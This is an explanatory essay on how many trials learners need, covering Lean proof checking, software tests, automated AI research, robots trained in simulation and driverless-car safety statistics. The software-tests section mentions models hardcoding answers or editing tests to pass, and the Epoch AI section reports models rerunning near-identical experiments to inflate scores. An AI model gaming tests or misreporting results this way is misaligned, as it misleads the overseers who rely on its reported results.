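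For someone who has to pay for new trials, a learner's past experience matters less than how many more trials it needs. Every person has to go through childhood separately, while a company can pretrain a model once and copy it to any number of laboratories. The copies will need few trials wherever the new problem resembles something in their training. Liu and colleagues recommend testing the opposite case, using games whose rules contradict what players expect, so that prior knowledge misleads them and they have to learn from the trials.

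## Mathematics, software and AI research: experiments that run on computers

Some research outside games also takes place entirely on computers. An attempt to prove a theorem, fix a program or train a better AI model needs no laboratory, and a failed attempt usually does no harm. But the amount of computation an attempt needs varies enormously. A computer can check a short proof in a fraction of a second, while a large training run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks.

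### Proof checkers

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one in which every step has been checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People could do this by hand, but there are so many steps that they nearly always use a computer. Lean is the most popular language for this among mathematicians, according to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026). Its library, Mathlib, holds a large body of verified mathematics that new proofs can build on.

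An author can prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even by writing the numbers as 2m and 2n and citing the rule that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). If the author writes 2mn by mistake, Lean rejects the line and displays what is left to prove. This shows the author where the mistake is, but not how to fix it. Lean gives the same answer every time, so one trial settles whether a proof works, whereas a chess engine developer may need tens of thousands of games to judge a change.

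AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving system, practised against Lean much as AlphaZero practised against itself. According to Silver and Sutton, it began with about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, then generated a hundred million more. Its network proposed next steps, a search tried combinations of them, and Lean checked whether each attempt was a complete proof. Training on the successful attempts let the system prove harder theorems later. To create enough practice problems, DeepMind used a language model to translate ordinary mathematics problems into Lean. Some translations were wrong, but this mattered little because a proof of a mistranslated problem is still a valid proof.

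In 2024 AlphaProof and a separate geometry system performed at silver-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The systems took up to three days on some problems, while human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

Even with a checker that tests each attempt quickly, guessing at random won't work. If a proof has 20 steps, with 100 plausible choices at each, there are 10⁴⁰ possible proofs, far too many for any computer to check. If a program has learned enough mathematics to narrow each step to two choices, only about a million remain.

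A checker also lets a program work on one part of a proof at a time. If a proof divides into 20 smaller results, called lemmas, and the program proves each about once in 1,000 attempts, it needs around 20,000 attempts in all. If it could check only the whole proof, it would have to get all 20 right at once, which would happen once in 10⁶⁰ attempts. Somebody still has to think of the right lemmas, because Lean can't check whether a true lemma is useful.

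### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function has a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The function's zeros help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. That is probably more Lean code than people had written in total.

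The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors, but the communities also had to make sure that it proved the Riemann hypothesis and not an easier statement under the same name. They put Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted, in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

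Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the fastest of these checks took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. It covered 1.47 million definitions and theorems, or about 7,500 a second. At an illustrative price of five cents per thread per hour, the check would cost 17 cents. An independent checker took 28 minutes on 80 threads. Human readers are much slower. Williams notes that mathematicians were still working through a rival 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI and shared with colleagues months earlier.

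None of these checks shows how much of the proof came from trying things against Lean and how much from what Claude already knew. Prior knowledge seems to have mattered a great deal. The code builds on Mathlib and also uses published results, which Rubinstein lists in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge contributed too. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

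The proof's length also suggests a great deal of machine work, though not all of it was necessary. A version posted five days later had 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and it also passed Rubinstein's checks. Separating the model's contribution from the checker's would require giving the same model the same problem without a checker. Even without that test, it is very unlikely that checking alone would have been enough, because a blind search would have had too many possible proofs to try.

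A proof checker such as Lean verifies only the statement it is given. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a count by the mathematics blog Xena, which found that in about 38 of 290 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main result. Papers without code can contain ordinary mathematical errors, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI had to retract three of them because of a sign error.

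### Software tests

Few programs come with a precise mathematical statement of what they should do, so programmers mostly rely on tests. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the right answer. Tests also let a company train a language model by reinforcement learning. The company takes a program with a known bug and lets the model attempt a repair, say, 16 times. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 if all the tests pass and 0 if any fails. If all 16 attempts pass, or all fail, the rewards don't distinguish better attempts from worse ones. The most useful bugs are therefore ones the model can fix some of the time, just as the most useful opponent for AlphaZero was one of its own strength.

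Tests cover only the inputs somebody thought to try. A program that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year passes on 2023, 2024 and 2025, but gets 2100 wrong. A program that passes 1,000 tests on randomly chosen inputs could still fail on as many as three inputs in 1,000. A formal proof would cover every input, if somebody could state exactly what the program should do.

Training a model to pass tests also rewards ways of passing them without writing correct code. The model could write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers, or change the tests if it has access to them. Tests also rarely measure whether other programmers can easily understand the code, so the model usually gets no reward for that.

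Results on work that is easy to grade can therefore overstate what AI models can do. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that the research group Epoch AI does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) put Fable 5.2 at 82% in November, but no model met the standard for employees on any task.

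### Training runs as trials

In AI research, one trial is usually a training run. A researcher changes the training method, trains a model and measures how good it is. Scores are noisy because they depend on the model's random starting parameters and the order of its training data. Training runs also cost far more than a proof check, so researchers test most ideas on small models first.

Small runs can mislead. Suppose method A gives an error rate of 50% in a small run and method B gives 60%. Each tenfold increase in computing power cuts A's error by 10% and B's by 15%. With 1,000 times the computing power, A is still slightly ahead, at 36.5% against 36.8%. With 10,000 times as much, B is ahead, at 31.3% against 32.8%. Researchers who tested only at the smallest size would choose the wrong method. If they tested at three sizes, they could see B catching up and predict that it would overtake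 A.

Small experiments are less useful for predicting results at larger scales when a method works only above a certain model size. One of the researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a laboratory with only small models could have dismissed one of the field's most important methods.

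### How much of the work agents can do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much faster the company's research goes with coding agents, AI systems that write and run code by themselves. In October, the agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better agents may account for only part of the rise.

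Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. Quick feedback can't fully explain the gap, since such code is fairly easy to test.

The median OpenAI researcher's daily use of the agents was worth $2,400 in October at list prices, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. It is less clear how much more research this produces. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the available computing power had also grown substantially. Researchers still criticised the agents' judgement. They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that OpenAI's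 coding agent Codex had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Epoch AI's test of invention

Inventing a new method is harder than completing a task that somebody else has defined. Owen and Bye (2026) tested invention directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* They asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method that would improve on a strong existing one by as much as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) did. SDPO is a recent method, published by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither of the two models had seen the SDPO paper.

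Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time and no internet access. It had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next. If each run took 30 chip-hours, an illustrative figure, the model could run 100 trials, compared with AlphaZero's 44 million.

Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, apparently by copying older methods. Its method slowed training, and at equal training times the figure fell to 15%. Fable's method brought no real improvement.

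Both models made their results look better by repeatedly running nearly identical experiments and keeping the best scores. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). If ten runs differ only by chance, the best score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, even if the method has no effect. Checking the same proof ten times in Lean, by contrast, would give the same result each time. Owen and Bye had to check every result by hand, which uses up some of the time that automation is supposed to save.

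Newer models that already knew about SDPO did better but still fell short of the published result. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the method. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments. The models therefore had trouble making a known idea work, as well as coming up with ideas. The test covers only one invention, so it is weak evidence of how models would do on others.

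Kirgis and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the authors rejected both. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* contrasts such work with the narrow tasks used in most tests, where success is easy to verify and agents have made clear progress.

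### Will computing power limit automated research?

If AI systems become as good at research as people, they will still have to wait for their experiments. In interviews in March 2024, Forethought asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine every employee replaced by 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. There would be 900 times as much thinking, while computing power for experiments would grow only at its usual rate. Most said the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run. They guessed that AI progress would become 2 to 20 times faster, and stressed how uncertain they were.

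If a project spends a quarter of its time waiting for runs to finish, even infinitely fast thinking can make it only four times faster. A 20-fold speed-up is possible only if waiting takes up at most a twentieth of the time. The interviewees disagreed about how much better planning could reduce the waiting. One thought that people already choose experiments well and that noise limits how much better anyone could do. Others expected large gains from avoiding runs that answer the wrong question. The interviewers spoke to only five people, all from their own professional networks, who probably expect faster progress than most of their colleagues.

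OpenAI's more recent survey suggests that computing power is scarce. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff to keep their coding agents, but only 30% of its computing power.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) that thought can partly replace computing. Davidson starts from a formula that economists use for production from labour and capital:

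Y = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of progress, L the amount of thinking and K the amount of computing power, all set to 1 today. ρ measures how easily thinking and computing power can replace each other. When ρ is negative and K stays at 1, the term L^ρ shrinks towards zero as thinking grows, so the pace cannot exceed (½)^(1/ρ). The table applies the formula to the interviewees' scenario, counting faster thinking as more thinking.

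| ρ | Pace with 900 times the thinking | Highest possible pace |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 17 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 30 | no limit |

The interviewees' range of 2 to 20 covers almost every row, so we can't use it to determine which value is right. Epoch AI had used −0.4, based on American manufacturing, to argue that software-only progress would soon stall. Davidson thinks the true value for AI research lies between −0.2 and 0. Economic estimates usually come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, rather than a thousandfold, and they measure the effect of adding workers rather than making them cleverer. AI companies can also learn a lot from small training runs, whereas a washing-machine factory can't learn much by building tiny washing machines.

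Davidson also argues that chips matter only because they run experiments. If better algorithms halve the computing power an experiment needs, the same chips can run twice as many. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models count, and those models keep growing. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, yet progress has not slowed. This is good evidence that these experiments aren't strictly necessary, though the number of researchers grew over the same period and may have made up for having fewer of them.

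In principle, enough minds could do all of a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, without computers. Davidson accepts that nobody could do this in practice. Researchers can realistically save computing power by designing better experiments, stopping hopeless runs early and extrapolating from small ones. They will save the least on methods that show no benefit until the model is large. Davidson gives more weight to the variety of routes to better AI, since progress requires only one that works despite the shortage of chips.

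A software intelligence explosion is a hypothesised period in which AI systems improve AI software ever faster without needing more chips. Davidson concludes that limited computing power probably won't hold back its early stages but could well hold back later ones. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that such an explosion would increase effective computing power for training at least 100,000-fold within a year. This estimate covers only AI research. One of Forethought's interviewees pointed out that robotics is short of data from the physical world, which arrives slowly however much thinking is available.

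## Robots trained in simulation and on real machines

A robot that folds shirts can practise on real shirts or simulated ones. Each real attempt takes minutes, and somebody usually has to lay out the next shirt. Simulated attempts take almost no time or labour, but simulated cloth doesn't behave quite like real cloth. The performance lost in moving from the simulator to the machine is called the sim-to-real gap. If the gap is small, the robot can learn in simulation, where practice is almost as quick and easy as it was for AlphaZero.

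### A hand that turned a Rubik's cube

In 2019 OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand in simulation to manipulate a Rubik's cube, without any practice on a real one. Ordinary software worked out which moves would solve the puzzle, so the hand only had to learn to turn the faces and flip the cube over without dropping it. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) reports roughly 13,000 years of simulated practice, which 920 computers ran in several months.

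The researchers couldn't correct all the many small errors in their simulator, so they varied the simulator at random to make the real world just one more variation. Training began with a single version, based on measurements of the real hand. A program then picked one property, such as the cube's size, set it to the edge of its current range and tested the hand. The program widened the range if the hand did well and narrowed it if the hand did badly. By the end, gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (the real figure is 9.8), the cube's width from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres and its mass from 36 to 158 grams.

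No single way of moving suits all these cubes, so the network controlling the hand had to infer what kind of cube it was holding. It had a memory, and in simulated tests its first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than its later ones, which took around 4 seconds each. When the researchers wiped the memory partway through, the flips slowed down again. The hand therefore probably learned something from the real cube in the first seconds of handling it, much as a language model learns a game's rules within its context window.

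Each real test required 26 face turns and 17 flips, enough to solve almost any scrambled cube. In ten trials, the best network completed at least half the sequence six times and the whole sequence twice. It used a special cube with sensors that reported the angles of its faces. With cameras alone, it got halfway twice and never finished. Because there were only ten trials, the true rate of full success with the special cube could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 51%.

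### Measuring the gap

Akkaya and colleagues measured the sim-to-real gap on an easier task, turning a plain block to a requested position. The table shows the average number of turns the hand completed before it dropped the block, ran out of time or reached the limit of 50 turns.

| How the simulator varied | Turns in simulation | Turns on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by people | 42.5 | 2.7 |
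| Ranges adjusted automatically, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Ranges adjusted automatically, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The real machine also changes over time. A network that had averaged 18.8 turns in OpenAI's previous project managed only 4.0 when the team ran it again, presumably because they had modified the hand since then.

A separate network located the cube in camera images. When trained on simulated pictures without random variation, it misjudged the cube's orientation by an average of 4° in simulation and 129° on real pictures, which is no better than guessing. After the team randomly varied the lighting, colours and camera positions in the training pictures, the average error was 6.5° in simulation and 7.8° on real pictures.

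Rigid objects that move freely are fairly easy to simulate, because their motion follows from their shape, their mass and the forces on them. Contact, friction and flexible parts are much harder. A Rubik's cube has 26 outer pieces that press on each other, give slightly and snap into line. The first simulated cube jammed too easily, so the researchers bevelled the edges of its pieces. They also added tendons and pulleys to the simulated fingers, because the real joints bent in a different order than the simulated ones. The physics software left out motor delays and backlash, the slack between a motor and the part it moves, so the team modelled these separately. Instead of trying to match the real cube's friction exactly, they relied on random variation to cover the difference.

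### Fusion plasma

Simulation worked better on a tokamak, a machine that looks far more complicated. A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel that uses magnetic fields to hold a very hot gas, called a plasma, away from its walls. Researchers hope to use tokamaks to generate electricity from nuclear fusion. The TCV tokamak in Lausanne has 19 control coils, and its controller has to adjust their voltages 10,000 times a second.

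Researchers get few attempts on the real TCV tokamak. It can sustain a plasma for at most three seconds and then needs 15 minutes to cool down and reset, and several research groups often share it (Google DeepMind, 2022). Even a group with sole use of it could make only about 32 attempts in an eight-hour day.

In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues trained a network on 5,000 parallel copies of a simulator, usually for one to three days. They varied only a few properties that they couldn't measure directly, including the plasma's electrical resistance and pressure, within ranges from earlier experiments.

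The team also knew that the simulator was unreliable under some conditions. Whenever a simulated plasma entered one of them, they ended the run and gave the network a large penalty, so it learned to stay where the simulator was accurate. They also penalized currents near zero, because the real power supplies sometimes stick at zero when the current in a coil changes direction. The network learned to raise the voltage and pass through zero quickly.

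The network then controlled the real plasma without further training. In the main test, the plasma's edge was typically within 0.75 centimetres of its target, compared with the researchers' goal of 2 centimetres. In another experiment, the network held two separate plasmas in the vessel for a fifth of a second. It could hardly have learned to do this from records of past experiments, which contain little or no data on new plasma shapes. Collecting such data on a real machine requires a good controller, whereas a simulator can generate it from equations.

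Those equations probably explain much of the difference from the robot hand. Physicists can calculate the magnetic forces on a plasma quite accurately, and the task involves nothing like a fingertip slipping on plastic. The simulator left out how heat spreads through the plasma, but the controller worked despite this omission.

Later work made simulated practice faster. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023) reports up to 65% better shape accuracy in simulation, at least a threefold cut in training time, and tests of the new controllers on TCV. In *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) studied how to shut a plasma down safely. Their learned simulator can run about 10,000 shutdowns a second on one graphics chip. The real machine, at four attempts an hour, would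 need 104 days to run that many.

### Seven arms and 580,000 grasps

Google had already shown that robots could learn from real practice alone if the task was simple enough. In *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018), seven robot arms practised picking objects out of bins, making 580,000 attempts over four months. They began with a crude hand-written routine that succeeded 15–30% of the time, and switched to the learned strategy once that succeeded 50% of the time.

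The training data came to about 800 robot-hours, or less than five days of continuous work per arm, so most of the four months was not spent grasping. The researchers collected the data over several experiments and reused all the earlier attempts each time, so they did not have to start again whenever they changed the method.

After these 580,000 attempts, the arms could pick up 87% of objects that weren't used in training. Another 28,000 attempts, made with the latest version of the strategy, raised this to 96%. These extra attempts made up less than 5% of the total but eliminated about two-thirds of the remaining failures. Kalashnikov and colleagues suggest that they let the system quickly correct cases where it had overestimated a grasp's chance of success. Older attempts were less useful for this because they came from strategies that made different mistakes.

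Grasping is about as close to a game as physical work gets, with several advantages all lacking in a task like making coffee. An attempt takes seconds, and a failed one does no harm. Each arm dropped its object back into the bin, ready for the next trial, and the system compared camera images to check whether the arm had picked anything up. People only had to change the objects every four hours during the working day, and the arms ran unattended at night.

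### Robots that improve on the job

Newer robots start with far more knowledge and need fewer trials. Many use a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. One such model, Physical Intelligence's π∗0.6, had already trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, mostly of other tasks, before it learned from practice at making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025, *π∗0.6*).

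The robot attempts the task many times while people record whether each attempt succeeds and sometimes take over the controls to correct a mistake. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until the robot finishes. An action counts as "positive" if it brings the robot closer to success than the network predicted, and usually as "negative" otherwise. The model that controls the robot then trains on all the actions and their labels. When the robot is put to use, its instructions include the word "positive" so that it produces actions like those with that label.

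On espresso and mixed laundry, practice more than doubled throughput (the number of successful completions per hour) and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. For box assembly, throughput fell after the first round of practice but had doubled by the end of the second. The two rounds had 960 attempts each, or 1,920 in total. That is about a three-hundredth of QT-Opt's total, but assembling a box can take up to ten minutes, while each of QT-Opt's attempts took a few seconds.

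According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), reinforcement learning from deployed robots has only recently become practical at scale. In *Learning While Deploying* (2026), 16 two-armed robots shared one model across eight tasks, including restocking groceries, and reached an average success rate of 95%.

The largest of these projects, described in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), used 96 robots and covered five tasks, such as folding T-shirts and packing a phone and its accessories into a box. People first taught the robots by demonstration and correction. The robots then practised alone, and their average failure rate fell from 19% to 2.67%. On phone packaging, success rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, compared with 75% for people operating the robots by remote control. The researchers ran 120 test trials per task on two robots that had not taken part in the practice.

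When a robot fails, the method takes the last few seconds before the failure, searches the whole fleet's successful attempts for similar moments, and trains more heavily on what those robots did next. With 16 robots, practice using this search raised the success rate for phone packaging from 79.2% to 86.7%. Simply imitating the fleet's successes, without the search, lowered it to 64.2%.

When each robot practiced for the same amount of time, larger fleets completed more trials and got better results. With only eight robots, practice made performance worse on two of the five tasks. In one working day, the 96 robots completed 9,834 attempts in 660 robot-hours. Something broke down every 22 minutes on average, but the other robots kept working, and faults took up only 1.3% of the fleet's time. If every robot had waited for the slowest one before each update, the fleet would have completed only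 a third as many attempts.

Training on real machines still takes a lot of human labor. The fleet finished about 24 attempts a minute, and operators had to judge each one and set up the next. The robots also fail too often to work alone. A success rate of 98.3% means one badly packed phone in 60, or roughly one every three hours for a robot running continuously.

### Do simulated trials limit what robots can learn?

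Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence, who worked on both QT-Opt and π∗0.6, argues in the essay *Sporks of AGI* that substitutes for real robot data will hold robots back. These substitutes include simulators, videos of people and hand-held grippers that people use to record movements. Each one helps only with behaviour that works both in the substitute and on the robot. A weak model can't distinguish the substitute from the robot, so it applies what it learned in one to the other. A stronger model distinguishes them and learns separate behaviour for each, so the useful overlap shrinks as models improve. Engineers can hide the differences from the model, but this also hides information it could have used. Levine would therefore use substitutes only to supplement real data.

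Without random variation in its training, OpenAI's camera network worked only on simulated pictures. Adding variation closed most of the gap between simulated and real pictures, but raised the error in simulation from 4° to 6.5°. That loss of accuracy was modest compared with the benefit of making the network work on real pictures, though it might be greater for a task that depends on fine detail.

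Levine expects deployed robots to supply real-world data. He told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that once robots are useful enough to deploy, they can learn from their own work, and that this cycle could start very soon. On the podcast Automated, he said robots learn best from tasks slightly beyond their current ability.

Almost everyone agrees that a robot needs some real practice, but some readers of Levine's essay disagreed with him about how much. One pointed out that tennis players build most of their skill in drills before they face strong opponents. Another suggested that simulators might improve faster than models learn to tell simulation from reality, since computer-generated images have become so realistic.

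Learned simulators make it more plausible to train robots in simulation. A world model learns how objects behave from data, much as EfficientZero's model learned Atari games, so engineers don't have to write the physics of every object by hand. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), reinforcement learning with feedback from a world model raised the average success rate on four real tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%. As with Atari, though, errors in the model limit what the robot can learn from practicing in it.

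When a robot fails at a tabletop task, the system in *F4R* (2026) rebuilds the scene in simulation and practises there. On four real tasks, the robots then succeeded 93.75% of the time in familiar conditions and 90% in new ones, without further human demonstrations. A rival method with the same budget, which imitated extra demonstrations, did 18.75 percentage points worse in the new conditions. The real failures determine what the robot practises, so it needs only a few. This fits Levine's advice to use simulation as a supplement, although most of the corrective practice is simulated.

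Some roboticists who used to avoid simulation have changed their minds, largely because testing on real robots takes so long. By Lehr's rule, it takes about 3,300 trials of each version to tell a robot that succeeds 92% of the time from one that succeeds 90%. At three minutes a trial, one robot would have to run non-stop for almost a week to test each version on a single task, and a general-purpose robot has hundreds of tasks to test.

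A simulator could test different versions of a robot's control network overnight, but it has to rank them in the same order as tests on the real robot would. In OpenAI's block-turning tests, a network trained with ranges of simulator settings chosen by people did slightly better in simulation than one trained for the same time with ranges set automatically. On the real robot hand, the first network completed only a fifth as many turns as the second.

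## Driverless cars and failures too rare to wait for

A robot that packs 98.3% of phones correctly is useful, but a car that completed only 98.3% of its journeys safely would be far too dangerous. Human drivers do much better. In 2013 American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or one every 92 million miles. Somebody who drives 12,000 miles a year would need more than 7,000 years to cover that distance.

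A driverless car can drive well for years without anyone learning whether it kills fewer people than human drivers do. By 2015 Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by themselves without a death. Cars ten times as deadly as human drivers would have had an 87% chance of doing the same.

### The rule of three

Suppose that each trial has the same small chance p of failing, whatever happened in the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after such a run, set this chance to 5%:

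(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, n trials without a failure would happen less than one time in twenty. A surgeon who has done 30 operations without a death could still have a death rate of about 10%.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to cars by treating each mile as a trial. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars kill no more often than human drivers, the cars would have to drive 3 / 0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The table also gives the report's figures for stricter tests and more common failures, with the time the same fleet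 would need for each.

| What the test has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate 20% better than the human one | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

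The first row assumes no deaths. If one death occurs, the 3 in the rule becomes about 4.7, and the cars need 435 million miles instead of 275 million. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) calculates how many extra miles are needed after a death when engineers already have other evidence that the system is safe. The difficult part is then deciding how much weight to give that evidence.

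The calculation also assumes that the failure rate stays the same throughout the test. Developers often update their software, and strictly speaking each update starts the count again.

### From test drivers to public service

Waymo, which began as Google's project in 2009, first tested its cars with trained operators who could take over at any moment. In October 2020 it opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area. In San Francisco it started in districts where people crash less than the county average. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, reports that after the commercial launch there, the cars drove mostly in busier places, where the expected human crash rate was over 30% above the county's.

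Waymo (2023) announced its first million driverless miles in February 2023, with two collisions serious enough to report to the police. The total reached 56.7 million miles by January 2025 and 271.3 million by June 2026. The company still opens new cities gradually. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported in September that Waymo was admitting users in Denver, San Diego and Tampa after tens of thousands had signed up, which brought the service to 14 cities. In October, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that anyone could hail a ride in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa. Waymo completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California alone in September, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

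### The safety record

Waymo compares its number of crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance. The human figures come from police reports and traffic counts in the same counties, with more weight on the areas where Waymo drives most. For injury crashes, the company also adjusts for the roughly one in three that go unreported to the police. The table covers 271.3 million miles, and the counts in its first three rows are calculated from the published percentages and differences.

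| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury, vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |

Waymo is measuring its own safety, but it has to report these crashes to the federal road safety regulator, and anyone can download the data. A peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), found a similar pattern over the first 56.7 million miles. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo also had 88% fewer insurance claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than human drivers, according to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing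 of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety equipment, it had 86% and 90% fewer. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that has to file reports. It compares only the mix of crash types, which needs no mileage data, and its results are consistent with Waymo's.

So the cars are very probably much safer than the average driver on the streets where they operate. Those are mapped city streets with hardly any snow. The comparison leaves out freeways because Waymo has driven too little on them to judge. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the cars' advantage over a sober, attentive driver would be smaller.

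Kalra and Paddock's figures looked hopeless partly because their examples assumed a small improvement. As with Lehr's rule, large differences take far fewer trials to detect than small ones. Waymo's advantage in avoiding serious injuries was already statistically significant at 56.7 million miles.

Waymo says it has not yet driven enough to show whether its cars reduce deaths. At the 2024 national rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the distance its cars had covered by June. If the cars cut deaths by 80% from the rate Kalra and Paddock used, about 580 million miles would give at least a four-in-five chance of showing that large a reduction. Waymo drove some 51 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, so at that pace it would reach that distance around the end of 2027. These estimates are only a rough guide, since Scanlon and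 his co-authors warn against judging a local fleet by national averages.

A simple count of deaths can also include some that are weak evidence of how well a driverless car drives. In August 2026 an SUV in Dallas hit a pedestrian and threw him about 30 feet into the path of an empty Waymo, which had already slowed to about 5 miles per hour. He hit its side and later died in hospital. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, reports that the police blamed nobody.

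### What can replace miles on the road

Some of the evidence can come from elsewhere. It helps to split the crash rate into two factors for each kind of situation, such as a child running out from behind a parked van, and add up the results:

crash rate = Σ (how often the situation arises per mile) × (chance of a crash when it does)

Simulation is most useful for the second factor. A simulator can run ten thousand encounters with such a child overnight, while a real car may have one in many thousands of miles. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But people had caused all of these crashes, so the test could not include crashes that only a driverless car would cause.

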